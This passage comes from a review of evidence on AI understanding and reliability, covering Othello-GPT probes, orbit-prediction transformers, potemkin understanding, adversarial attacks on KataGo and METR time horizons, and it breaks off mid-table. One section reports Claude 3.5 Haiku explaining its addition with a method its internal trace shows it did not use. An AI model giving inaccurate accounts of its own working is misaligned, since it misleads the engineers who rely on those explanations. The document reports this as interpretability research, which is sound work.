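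One could try to repair the proof by arguing that people can carry out any algorithm, including unpredictable ones, so human behaviour must contain some of the hard cases. Guerzhoy replies that people need pen and paper for long calculations. If the examples include the written working, learning becomes easier. If they leave it out, the problem may be hard only in an uninteresting way, just as nobody can learn to predict messages that a person encrypts with a secret random key.

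A successful proof would also have to allow for the structure built into a learner. Networks designed for images learn them easily because their structure suits that of images. Van Rooij seems to accept such a qualification, since a report of a talk by her in Neerlandistiek (2024) describes the theorem as holding "without additional assumptions on the class of models".

Guerzhoy claims only that nobody has proved human behaviour unlearnable, not to have shown that it is learnable. Even a repaired proof would apply most directly to systems that imitate people, and most capability thresholds don't require imitation.

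### Whether minds can be modelled at all

Landgrebe and Smith (2026) make a more sweeping claim in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, repeating the argument of their 2022 book that AGI is impossible. They argue that computers can only run mathematical models, and that mathematics can describe complex systems only partially and for limited purposes. In their view, human intelligence comes from such a system, made up of the body and brain in a natural and social environment.

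The technical part of the argument is about ergodicity. A process is ergodic if one long run has the same averages as many separate runs. Dice throws are ergodic, because one die thrown 6,000 times shows about as many sixes as 6,000 dice thrown once. Landgrebe and Smith borrow a counterexample from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round of a gamble, a player's money is multiplied by either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. The average factor is 1.05, so the average wealth of a large group grows by 5 percent a round. But a player who wins half of her rounds loses 10 percent of her money for every two rounds she plays, because 1.5 × 0.6 is 0.9. If everyone starts with $100, the expected wealth after 100 rounds is about $13,000, while the typical player has 52 cents.

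Landgrebe and Smith argue that human behaviour and its surroundings are non-ergodic too, so a record of the past never adequately represents the future. The guarantees of machine learning require new cases to come from the same source as the training cases, as in PAC learning. Landgrebe and Smith are right that the guarantee lapses when this condition fails, but a system can still work without it. The forager's rule, for example, might work well in the next wood.

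A process can be non-ergodic and still be modelled. Peters's gamble is non-ergodic, and a few lines of arithmetic describe it completely. Landgrebe and Smith accept this but say that the example doesn't generalise to real complex systems, because those systems lack such regular patterns. Their argument therefore depends on this claim about complex systems, which they support with a list of properties, such as constant evolution and sensitivity to context, rather than with a theorem that rules out adequate models.

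Landgrebe and Smith discuss two mathematical replies. One uses the universal approximation theorem, under which a large enough neural network can match any continuous function as closely as anyone likes on a closed and bounded range of inputs. They answer that the theorem doesn't show that training will find the right network, and that it assumes a fixed function and range. Both points are correct, and the polynomial that matched the sine wave only near zero illustrates the second.

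The other reply is that the brain is a physical system, so a powerful enough computer could simulate it. Landgrebe and Smith agree that the mind is purely physical, but they object that the principle behind this reply is an unproven conjecture about physics, as Fox also acknowledged. They also object that nobody could measure the starting state of the roughly 10^26 particles in a brain. Even an exact simulation, they add, would follow only one of the many courses a brain might take, so it would not predict an open environment.

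This is a good objection to a plan for copying a particular brain, but a capability threshold doesn't require a copy or a forecast of the whole environment. A simulation that followed one possible life of a well-educated adult would do everything that adult did, and several definitions of AGI require little more.

Landgrebe and Smith also allow for partial models. *Why machines do not understand* (2023) compares what machines can achieve with a weather forecast, which partially emulates the weather. Forecasts are useful for several days despite chaos, so a partial model can be good enough. The remaining question is whether partial models can cover enough tasks to reach a broad threshold. Landgrebe and Smith think they can't because, they say, intelligence means responding well to new situations without preparation, as human brains do.

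If they are right about brains, at least one kind of physical system can deal with new situations despite knowing very little about the world. They can reply that nobody will ever describe mathematically how it does this, but that is a prediction about future research. Guerzhoy points out that, for learning in general, whether past experience is a good guide depends on what our universe is like. Anyone who says a machine can't learn from experience therefore needs evidence about our universe.

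Landgrebe and Smith make the testable prediction that constantly renewed tests, made from data that developers keep out of training, will show that machines can't cope with word sequences missing from their training material. Taken literally, this is too strong, because almost any request of a few sentences is a sequence that nobody has written before, and language models answer many such requests well. A weaker version, that machines will fail at new kinds of problem, is more plausible but harder to test, because someone has to decide what counts as a new kind. Landgrebe and Smith also concede that flaws in existing tests don't prove their thesis, and that models still make measurable, if more modest, progress on tests designed to keep the answers out of training.

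### Competence outside the goals

None of these arguments undermines the theorem of Richens and colleagues. In the environments it covers, an agent that is competent at a wide range of multi-step goals must have at least an approximate model. But the model may not be adequate for anything beyond those goals.

Richens and colleagues compare their theorem with Richens and Everitt's earlier one and show that coping with new environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one. Suppose that a lamp and a conveyor belt in the robot's warehouse only ever come on together, when the robot presses a switch. The lamp might trigger the belt through a light sensor, or the belt's motor might power the lamp. If the robot knows how often the switch works, it can plan perfectly for any goal involving either of them without knowing which one drives the other.

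If the bulb then burns out, parcels stop moving if the lamp triggers the belt, but nothing else changes if the motor powers the lamp. Even if the robot was perfect at every goal in the old warehouse, an investigator who had recovered its entire model from those goals could not tell whether it would know what to do. She would have to see how it coped with changes like a broken bulb, and Richens and Everitt's theorem requires this kind of competence.

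## Experiments on what competent AI systems understand

Researchers can put real AI systems in the position of the warehouse robot with the burnt-out bulb. They take a system that does one task well, change the task in a way that shouldn't trouble anyone who understands the subject, and count the mistakes. Engineers call this kind of difference between a system's training cases and its later cases a distribution shift. Researchers can also look inside the system to see what it computes.

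### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

In the early 1600s, Johannes Kepler worked out that planets move in ellipses. This let him predict their positions very well, but he couldn't explain why the orbits were ellipses. Newton later derived them from a law of gravitation that also explains tides and falling stones. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a neural network that learns to predict orbits also learns Newton's law.

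They simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, to predict each planet's next position from the earlier ones. Its predictions were very accurate, even for solar systems that were not in its training data. One step ahead, its average squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that of assuming the planet stays put. A hundred steps ahead, it was still about 1,000 times smaller.

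Newton's law gives the force between a sun and a planet with masses m₁ and m₂ at a distance r:

F = Gm₁m₂/r².

A network that used Newton's law to predict orbits should need few examples to learn to report the force. Vafa and colleagues gave the network the true forces at 1 percent of the points in our own solar system's orbits and trained it to fill in the rest, which it did badly. They then trained it on the size of the force in thousands of simulated systems and had another program search for the formula that best fitted its answers. Five samples produced five different formulas. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which ignores the distance and one of the two masses. The same search found Newton's law all five times from the answers of a simple method given the true masses, positions and velocities, so the task was possible.

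The network's failure shows that a system can match Newton's predictions of where planets go without being able to answer a closely related question about why they move that way. It doesn't show that the network had learned nothing about orbits, since Kepler would have failed this test too.

Vafa and colleagues also ran a small test on three language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro), whose training text included plenty of physics. Each model received a planet's coordinates at 450 moments and a number labelled "Outcome" for 10 of those moments, and had to supply the other outcomes. The researchers told the models that the planet was orbiting a sun, but not that the outcomes were forces. Most of the answers were poor.

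A physicist could solve the puzzle by multiplying each outcome by the square of the distance. In the published example, the product is about 0.0212 at both (−26.06, −7.01) and (−26.04, −7.08). At (−20.28, −15.66), where the squared distance is about 657, the outcome should therefore be about 0.0212/657, or 0.000032. But she would have to think of this, and Vafa and colleagues did not report how well people did on the puzzle. The test covered only five solar systems, and nobody appears to have run it on newer models. A model that can write and run its own code could try thousands of formulas in a few minutes, so the result is weak evidence about the systems of 2026.

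### Seeing two positions or a hundred

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Kepler to Newton* that part of the orbit network's trouble came from the form of its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own symbol. The network started with no information that bin 3,000 is next to bin 3,001, and it never fully learned the order. When Liu and colleagues tried to read positions back from its symbols, points along a circular orbit came out as fuzzy clouds. Because the network couldn't measure distance, it had little chance of computing a force that depends on it.

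Liu and colleagues instead trained networks on the raw coordinates. They added small random errors to the past positions during training so that the networks learned to tolerate their own mistakes. They then varied how many past positions a network could see and looked in its internal activity for the force on the planet and the measurements of the planet's elliptical orbit. The table gives the share of the variation in each quantity that they could recover from this activity with a linear formula.

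| Past positions visible | Force | Ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.9% | about 90% |
| 100 | about 90% | 99.8% |

The network given 100 positions seems to work like Kepler, fitting an ellipse and continuing it, while the network given two seems to work like Newton. The first network also predicted more accurately, because a curve fitted to many points is less sensitive to errors in any one of them. Anyone who judged the networks only by their predictions would therefore prefer the one with the less exact understanding of force.

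The Newtonian result is less surprising than it sounds. Over a short time step Δt, a planet's next position is approximately

r_next = 2r_now − r_before + (Δt)²a,

where a is its acceleration, or the force divided by its mass. A network that sees only two positions can hardly predict the third without computing something close to a. The sun also had the same mass in every orbit, so the experiment did not test whether the network had learned how force depends on mass. Liu and colleagues suggest that a network that had learned the mechanism would cope better with unfamiliar situations, but they present this as speculation. Even their two-position network would presumably go wrong near a second star, because it only ever learned the pull of one. They also did not repeat Vafa and colleagues' test of retraining a network to report forces, so nobody knows whether the improved networks would pass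 it.

People's understanding of motion is patchy too. In an experiment published in 1980 by the psychologist Michael McCloskey and colleagues, students looked at a drawing of a ball shooting out of a curved tube. Many expected the ball to keep curving, although it would go straight. Most of the students presumably understood motion well enough to catch a ball, but many couldn't predict its path out of the tube.

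### A game board inside a network

In the board game Othello, a player places a disc to trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. One move can flip discs all over the board, so a list of past moves doesn't directly show which colour is on which square. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) reviews experiments on Othello-GPT, a network that learned to predict legal moves from such lists without seeing a board or the rules. When Li and colleagues trained it in 2023, they left out every game that began with a certain move, about a quarter of all possible games. The network still produced legal moves in those games, so it could not have been relying on memory alone.

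Li and colleagues then trained small separate networks, called probes, to predict the contents of each square from Othello-GPT's internal activity. The best probes were wrong only 1.7 percent of the time. Nanda and colleagues later found that much simpler probes worked if they were trained to label pieces as "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white.

A probe shows that information is present in a network, but not that the network uses it. To test whether it does, both teams altered the network's internal record of the board, for example by changing a disc from black to white. The network then produced moves that were legal on the altered board but not on the real one. This is good evidence that the record helps determine the moves.

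Vafa and colleagues tested whether a network uses such a record when it learns a new task. Their Othello transformer chose legal moves more than 99 percent of the time. They gave each board position a random label, 0 or 1, trained the network on 100 labelled examples, and checked whether it gave the same answer when different orders of moves led to the same board. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance, it scored 0.70, while an identical network that had never trained on Othello scored 0.71.

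The trained network also tended to confuse different boards that allow the same next moves. Another network, retrained to draw the whole board, often got squares wrong in ways that left the legal moves unchanged. This fits with the earlier experiments. Training had rewarded only legal moves, so the networks kept a record of the board accurate enough to produce them.

The low scores exaggerate the problem, though. Because the labels were random, even someone who could see the board might have guessed that similar positions had similar labels, and that would have lowered their score on the measure of how well a network tells positions apart. The Othello training clearly helped on more sensible questions. When Vafa and colleagues retrained the transformer to judge which colour had more discs, it was right 96 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent for a network without that training.

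People would probably do worse than Othello-GPT at its task, because most players who heard only a list of moves would lose track of the board within a few turns. Beckmann and Queloz report that researchers have since found similar internal representations of the board in larger and more recent language models they trained on Othello. Nobody seems to have run the random-label test on those models.

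### Three grades of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz use such findings to replace the question of whether language models understand with a scale. They describe three grades of grasping connections, each with its own evidence inside the network:

- conceptual understanding, in which one internal "feature" links many different descriptions of the same thing;
- state-of-the-world understanding, in which links between features match the facts, including facts that change, like the position on a board;
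- principled understanding, in which a compact procedure takes the place of many memorised cases.

Their main example of the first is a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, a model from the AI company Anthropic. The feature responded to pictures of the bridge and to descriptions of it in several languages, and it responded most strongly only to that bridge. When Anthropic's researchers held the feature at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, it answered, "I am the Golden Gate Bridge." As with Othello-GPT, the intervention showed that the feature affects the model's output.

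Nanda and colleagues trained a small network to add on a clock with 113 hours. On this clock 55 + 71 is 13, because 126 is 13 more than a full turn. They trained it on only part of the addition table. At first the network memorised those sums and failed on the others, but after about 10,000 passes through them, its accuracy on the others rose to nearly 100 percent.

The researchers found that the network had learned to treat numbers as angles. To add a and b, it turned through one angle and then the other, so that a full turn brought it back to the start. It then scored every possible answer c by

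cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113),

which is highest when c is correct. The number k is how many times the scale from 0 to 112 winds around the circle. With k = 1, the correct answer barely beats its neighbours. A larger k separates the neighbours but lets in other wrong answers. The network solved this by adding the scores for five values of k. Two values, chosen here for illustration, are enough to show how it works:

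| Answer | k = 1 | k = 20 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| Wrong by 1 | 0.998 | 0.44 | 1.44 |
| Wrong by 17 | 0.59 | 0.998 | 1.58 |

On any single score, a wrong answer comes almost level with the correct one, but on the total the correct answer is well ahead. The network could therefore do sums that were not in its training data, which a memorised table would not have covered.

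Even if none of these mechanisms amounts to understanding, as someone who agrees with Searle would say, the scale is still useful for predicting where a system will fail. A network that has learned the procedure should fail less often on new sums than one that has memorised a table. But the clearest case of principled understanding comes from a tiny network that learned a single task. Beckmann and Queloz also point out that such a procedure is fixed once training ends. They say language models have more difficulty working out a new principle on the spot, as Chollet's ARC puzzles require. In 2026 the best models reached about 98 percent on the original set of those puzzles, according to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests.

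### How a language model adds 36 and 59

Large language models mix good and bad methods. Two Anthropic papers, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) and its companion on the method, *Circuit Tracing*, trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, adds two numbers. According to Beckmann and Queloz's summary, when the model adds 36 and 59, one path through the network estimates that the answer is around 92. Other paths work out how the answer ends, including one that determines that the last digit is 5.

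Numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, so an estimate that is off by less than 5 is enough to choose between them. Only 95 is less than 5 away from 92, so the rough estimate and the last digit together give the exact answer.

When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it described the method that schools teach: add 6 and 9, carry the 1, then add the tens. That method is correct, but the trace had shown a different one. The model probably learned to explain addition from explanations that people had written, but learned to do addition by getting sums right in training. The mismatch wouldn't matter to someone who needs only the sum, but it would mislead an engineer who used the explanation to predict the model's mistakes. She would look for errors in carrying, when the model might instead go wrong because its estimate was off by more than 5.

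To produce the trace, the researchers replaced parts of the model with simpler components trained to behave in nearly the same way, so some of what they found may belong to the replacement rather than the model. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three other language models and concluded that they represent numbers on a helix and add by manipulating it. The two accounts may be compatible, because a position on a helix can give both a number's rough size and its last digit, just as a step's height and direction do on a spiral staircase with ten steps to each turn.

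People can usually explain how they did a sum because they did it in steps, but they are much worse at explaining skills they don't perform in steps, such as recognising a face. Many newer models write out their working before they answer, and some may actually add by carrying the 1. Nobody appears to have published the same trace for the leading models of 2026.

Beckmann and Queloz think this mixture of methods is typical. They cite research on logic puzzles that found a circuit that handles the form of an argument correctly. The research also found that other circuits, which respond to whether the statements are plausible, can override it. The model is then less likely to accept a valid argument if its premises are absurd, a mistake psychologists have long known people make too. A model can therefore contain a sound method and still answer wrongly, and one correct answer doesn't show which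 method it will use on the next question.

### Defining a concept and misapplying it

Exams rest on the assumption that a few good answers show a general grasp of the subject. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues argue in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) that this is reasonable for people because they misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks that the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a single question can expose the error.

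They put this in terms of sets. An interpretation f of a concept sorts examples into valid and invalid. Let f* be the correct interpretation and F the set of interpretations that people actually have. A set of questions S is a "keystone" if

f = f* on S implies f = f* everywhere, for every f in F.

A language model's interpretation may lie outside F, in which case the model could answer every question in S correctly and still be wrong elsewhere. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages that supposedly impressed Catherine the Great.

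To find out how common it is, they tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme and the sunk cost fallacy. The models defined the concepts correctly 94 percent of the time. After a correct definition, they still got many questions about using the concept wrong:

| Task | Published rate | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether something is an example | 0.55 | about 28% |
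| Produce an example | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit something so that it is, or isn't, an example | 0.40 | 40% |

The first rate is twice the share of wrong answers, because guessing would be right half the time. In one case, OpenAI's GPT-4o correctly explained a rhyme scheme, filled a gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then correctly answered that the words didn't rhyme.

In a second test, each model answered a question, made up related questions, answered those and then marked its own answers. One made-up question was about two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers. The model correctly answered that they were third cousins, but then marked that answer as incorrect. On average, the models' marks were wrong about 31 percent of the time.

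The study's biggest weakness is that it doesn't measure how often people make the same mistakes. Mancoridis and colleagues say that people who understood the concepts wouldn't make them, but they support this with examples rather than a human score. This gap is common. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of language-model tests, found a human comparison in only 146 papers and none in 305.

People do misapply ideas they could state. In the 1980s the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a politically active woman called Linda and asked which was more likely, that she was a bank teller or that she was a bank teller and a feminist. Most people chose the second, which can't be more likely than the first. So did most of a group of doctoral students trained in probability, who could surely have stated the rule. Under the potemkin study's definitions, a person who passes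 the keystone questions can't have potemkin understanding, so the claim that only machines have it follows partly from those definitions.

The scoring is also strict in places. Critics might say a definition alone is too easy a test, so Mancoridis and colleagues also required correct answers to several questions about using the concept. This improved the results only modestly. But they counted a model as understanding a concept only if it then answered 10 more questions correctly, and someone who is right 95 percent of the time has only a 60 percent chance of getting 10 in a row. Some of the psychology examples came from Reddit posts, and experts might reasonably disagree about whether a writer shows a particular bias.

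All the models in the study date from early 2025 or before, and there seems to be no published retest on 2026 models. The study gives mixed evidence about how newer models would do. The researchers also asked models to produce an example of a concept and later judge whether it was one. GPT-4o contradicted itself in about 32 percent of cases, while o3-mini, a model trained to reason before answering, did so in fewer than 2 percent. But o3-mini was worse than GPT-4o at grading its own answers. Until someone repeats the tests on newer models, a model's correct definition of a concept is weak evidence that it can use the concept, and anyone who relies on that ability should test it directly.

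### Go programs with a blind spot

In Go, even performance far above human level can depend on the opponent. By the late 2010s, the best programs could beat every professional. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent to exploit one of these programs, KataGo. The opponent won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although it was not good at Go in general.

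A group of stones in Go is captured when it has no empty points next to it. In the best-known attack, the attacker lets KataGo's stones form a ring around a small group and then gradually surrounds the ring. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it is too late to save the stones. The attack also worked against other strong programs without further training. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur who worked on the research, learned the attack and used it to win 14 of 15 games against KataGo in early 2023 without a computer's help.

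Such positions rarely come up in normal play, so the flaw had almost no effect on KataGo's results. If a program met one in every 10,000 ordinary games and always lost it, its win rate would fall by only 0.01 percentage points. But an opponent who can create the position at will can make it come up in most games. Whether KataGo is better than any human at Go therefore depends on whether the humans know the trick, just as Majumdar's verdict on AGI depends on the mix of tasks.

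Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tried three repairs. They trained some programs on hand-made examples of the dangerous positions, trained others against a series of new attackers, and changed the design of the network. Some of the repaired programs resisted the old attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all of them, mostly with other versions of the ring. The programs had learned to recognise particular rings, but not a general fact about rings that would have protected them. It is unclear whether Go programs released since would do better.

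A professional who lost to the ring would probably see why and avoid it in the next game, whereas KataGo plays the next game the same way. The comparison is a little unfair, because KataGo's attackers could practise against an unchanging copy of it for as long as they liked. Nobody has been able to practise against a human professional like that, and people may have blind spots that only this kind of practice would reveal.

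## How small errors add up over long tasks

KataGo's blind spot hardly affected its results in ordinary play, partly because losing one game doesn't make it lose the next. In a long task, however, one mistake can spoil all the work that follows, so an understanding that is good enough for one step may not be good enough for a hundred steps in a row.

Suppose a clerk adds up 100 invoices and has a 99 percent chance of entering each amount correctly. If her mistakes are independent and any one of them makes the total wrong, her chance of getting the right total is 0.99^100, or about 37 percent. With 99.9 percent accuracy, it would be about 90 percent. In general, if each of n independent steps succeeds with probability p, all of them succeed with probability p^n.

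The same arithmetic looks better from the other direction, as Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, point out. Solving p^n = s for n gives the number of steps the clerk can complete with a probability s of making no mistakes:

n = ln(s)/ln(p).

| Accuracy per step | Chance of 100 correct steps | Steps possible with a 50% chance of no mistakes |
|---|---|---|
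| 90% | 0.003% | about 7 |
| 99% | 37% | about 69 |
| 99.9% | 90% | about 693 |
| 99.99% | 99% | about 6,931 |

A clerk who processes each invoice with 99 percent accuracy has a 50 percent chance of getting through 69 invoices without an error. Raising her accuracy to 99.5 percent doubles that number to 138. Someone who tested her only on single invoices would see a gain of half a percentage point and might conclude that progress had almost stopped.

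The formula assumes that accuracy stays the same throughout the task. Sinha and colleagues tested this by giving language models a job much like the clerk's. Each model received a list that paired common words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. It then received one word per turn and had to add that word's number to a running total. The job needed no planning or outside knowledge, and most of the models were almost perfect on the first turn. But when they had to answer without writing out their working, even the best model had less than a 50 percent chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. At a constant 99 percent accuracy per turn, it would have had an 86 percent chance.

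Part of the trouble was that mistakes led to more mistakes. When the researchers planted wrong answers in the record of earlier turns, the models made more new errors at turn 100. Larger models did better when a long record contained no errors, but not when it was full of them. A plausible explanation is that language models learn to continue a text in the most likely way, and a text full of mistakes is likely to continue with more of them.

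Models trained to reason before answering did not have this problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong. OpenAI's GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers in one go and be right at least 80 percent of the time. If its error rate was constant, that means about one mistake in 10,000 additions. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 could add 432 numbers at the same level of accuracy. A spreadsheet would do these sums more accurately than either model, so the test shows how accurately the models carry out steps rather than how useful they are.

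### Time horizons

Most work doesn't divide into equal, countable steps. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, instead measures a task by how long a skilled person takes to do it. An AI system's 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which it is expected to succeed on half its attempts. The system may finish much faster or slower than the person.

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the method. METR's tasks mostly involve software, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays professionals to attempt them, averages the times of those who succeed, and relies on expert estimates where it has no usable times. Each AI system then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

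P(success) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β).

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the 50 percent horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80 percent horizon is h/4^(1/β), where the same curve crosses 80 percent.

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simpler curve. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested that an AI agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of human time, just as a radioactive atom has a constant chance of decaying. The 50 percent horizon is then the agent's half-life. An agent with a 50 percent chance of completing Monday's work has a 25 percent chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. With a constant failure rate, the 50 percent horizon is always

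ln(0.5)/ln(0.8) ≈ 3.1

times the 80 percent horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR had measured 59 minutes and 15 minutes. That is a ratio of about 4, which Ord considered close enough given the noise in the data.

Claude Opus 4.5 fit a constant failure rate much less closely. In a January note on the limits of the method, METR (2026) gave its 50 percent horizon on the original set of tasks as 4 hours 49 minutes. METR put its 80 percent horizon at 27 minutes, about one-eleventh as long, whereas a constant failure rate would have made it 93 minutes. OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a much shorter 50 percent horizon, just under three hours, but a slightly longer 80 percent horizon of 32 minutes. Which model could handle longer tasks therefore depends on the success rate required.

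### Easy and hard tasks

One explanation is that agents become less likely to fail as they get further into a task. Hamilton (2026) fitted METR's data with a curve that allows for this, P = exp(−(t/λ)^k), where λ sets the time scale. The failure rate is constant if k is 1, falls during the task if k is below 1 and rises if k is above 1. Hamilton found that k was roughly 0.6 to 0.9 for the leading models and 0.37 for people. This persuaded Ord to give up the constant rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. On this curve, the 50 percent horizon is 3.1^(1/k) times as long as the 80 percent horizon. For people that is about 21 times, so a wide gap between the two horizons is not unique to machines.

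But the same gap can appear even if the failure rate within each task stays constant. Suppose that 40 percent of tasks are hard for an agent, with a half-life of 30 minutes, while the rest are easy, with a half-life of 18 hours. Across all tasks, the agent's 50 percent horizon is about 4 hours 46 minutes and its 80 percent horizon about 28 minutes, almost exactly the figures for Opus 4.5. The agent has failed most of the hard tasks by the two-hour mark, so its successes on longer tasks come almost entirely from the easy ones. Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that any METR curve with a ratio of 4 or more could arise from a mixture of constant failure rates.

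There is good evidence that METR's tasks are mixed in this way. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If its chance of success had been 50 percent on every task, six attempts would all have had the same result on only about 3 percent of the tasks.

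Trying again may help when the system fails at random, but not on a task it always fails. A user who can recognise the tasks it always completes can rely on it for those, even though its average success rate is only 50 percent.

Some of the gap also comes from how METR fits the curve. Its formula makes success almost certain on very short tasks, so a few failures there flatten the whole curve, which lowers the 80 percent horizon and raises the 50 percent one. In a March note on modelling choices, METR (2026) tried counting every attempt by Claude Opus 4.6 at tasks under 15 minutes as a success. This improved the model's record, but its 50 percent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80 percent horizon almost doubled to more than 2 hours.

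The time a task takes people is also an imperfect measure of its difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found that METR's tasks hardly get harder for AI systems as the time people need rises from about 2 to 30 minutes. In that range, a small change in a system's success rate can greatly change its time horizon, so an 80 percent horizon of 27 minutes is less precise than it looks.

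Repeated attempts are a better way to test whether an agent's failure rate changes during a task. Suppose an agent does a one-hour task twice. If its failure rate is constant, it should succeed both times about as often as it succeeds once at a two-hour task. If the rate falls as it works, it is less likely to fail in the second hour of the long task than in the first, so it should complete the long task more often than it succeeds at both short attempts. The comparison works even when some tasks are harder than others, provided the mix of difficulty is the same at every length.

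Zhao applied a version of this test to METR's data and found no clear evidence of a falling failure rate in any model. For the five strongest models in the older data, the results suggested a rising rate. In the newer data, that finding disappeared when Zhao used only tasks that people had actually timed. Even a clear result would be hard to interpret, because a two-hour task is not just two one-hour tasks in a row and may be more than twice as hard for an AI system. The mismatch for Opus 4.5 therefore shows that its success is uneven and poorly described by a single half-life, but it doesn't show whether the model gets more reliable as it works.

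### The latest readings

When METR (2026) enlarged its task set from 170 to 228 in January, its estimate for Opus 4.5 rose to 320 minutes, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 170 to 729. In March it corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had raised the 50 percent horizons of recent models by up to about a quarter. After the correction, Opus 4.6 had a 50 percent horizon of about 12 hours and an 80 percent horizon of a little over one hour, again a ratio of about 10. Excluding METR's public tasks reduced the 50 percent horizon to just over 7 hours.

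In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a 50 percent horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned, "Measurements above 16 hrs are unreliable with our current task suite." The suite contained only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, none longer than 30 hours, and METR had timed people on only five of them. METR (2026) had already reported in February that the suite was nearly saturated, meaning that few of its tasks were still too hard for the best models.

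These figures also apply only to the kinds of task METR uses. In its January note, METR reported horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer by looking at the screen.

### Noticing and repairing mistakes

The multiplication applies only to mistakes that stay in the work. If the clerk gets 1 percent of the invoices wrong but notices and fixes nine-tenths of those mistakes, only one invoice in 1,000 stays wrong. Her chance of getting the right total rises from 37 to 90 percent, as if she had been ten times more accurate in the first place. In general, if an agent repairs a share r of its mistakes, the chance that all n steps end up right is

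(1 − (1 − p)(1 − r))^n.

She could also check in batches, comparing each subtotal of 10 invoices with a bank statement and redoing the batch once if it is wrong. Her chance of a correct total would then be about 91 percent, for about 10 percent more work. An agent that measured a chaotic system every day and made small corrections benefited in the same way, because its errors had little time to grow.

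Rechecking work catches slips more easily than false beliefs. An engineer who has never heard of relativity can recheck his calculations and still set a satellite clock wrongly, because his theory gives the same answer each time. He discovers the error only when he compares the clock with one on the ground. An agent with approximate understanding can therefore do much longer tasks when it gets feedback on its errors. A programmer can get this feedback as soon as she runs her code and it crashes, while a lawyer may not learn about a gap in a contract until years later.

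Human experts' success rates fall more slowly on long tasks than a constant failure rate would predict. In METR's data, people succeeded about half the time at tasks of an hour and a half. Twelve hours is eight times as long, so a constant failure rate would have reduced their success rate to 0.5^8, or about 0.4 percent, but Ord noted that it was still above 20 percent. He suggested that people might be better at correcting earlier failures, but also pointed out that the data combine people of different abilities, which would produce the same pattern.

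Reading what agents did provides more direct evidence. Kwa and colleagues compared failed attempts by an early version of GPT-4 and a newer model, and found the newer one much better at adapting to mistakes instead of repeating failed actions. Agents still struggled when they had no clear feedback or had to search for the information they needed. In Sinha and colleagues' experiment, telling models to check their own answers did not fully stop old errors from causing new ones. The reasoning models avoided making extra errors, but this doesn't show that they went back to fix a total that was already wrong.

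The leading models of 2026 are probably better at finding and correcting their own mistakes. METR describes its typical multi-hour task as debugging a complicated system, where each fix reveals a new problem, and an agent could hardly succeed without finding and correcting faults. But success on long tasks doesn't show what share of its own mistakes an agent catches. A better experiment, along lines Zhao suggests, would be to run agents repeatedly on a quarter, a half and the whole of the same task, and plant errors along the way to see which ones they repair.

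### Measuring reliability

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, published in 2026, argues that greater capability does not automatically bring greater reliability, so researchers should measure reliability separately. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) borrows four aspects of it from safety-critical engineering:

- consistency, or whether an agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task under the same conditions;
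- robustness, or how well it copes when conditions change;
- predictability, or whether it can recognise when it is likely to fail;
- safety, or how much harm its failures do.

A time horizon doesn't fully measure any of these. Two agents that each fail half their tasks have the same horizon, even if only one of them warns the user beforehand.

Consistency is the easiest of the four to add to a time horizon. Zhao cites a 2026 study by Alfredo Merlet Echavarría, who calculated the task length at which METR's models have a 50 percent chance of succeeding four times out of four. On average, this length was about 2.3 or 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary horizon. With a constant failure rate, it would have been four times shorter, because succeeding four times at a task would be as likely as succeeding once at a task four times as long. The models are therefore more consistent than the half-life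 model implies, though this includes consistently failing the same tasks.

Very high success rates are much harder to measure. The table extends three curves from the original figures for Opus 4.5. The constant-rate curve matches only the model's 50 percent horizon, while the other two also match its 80 percent horizon.

| Success rate | Constant failure rate | METR's type of curve | Hamilton's type of curve |
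|---|---|---|---|
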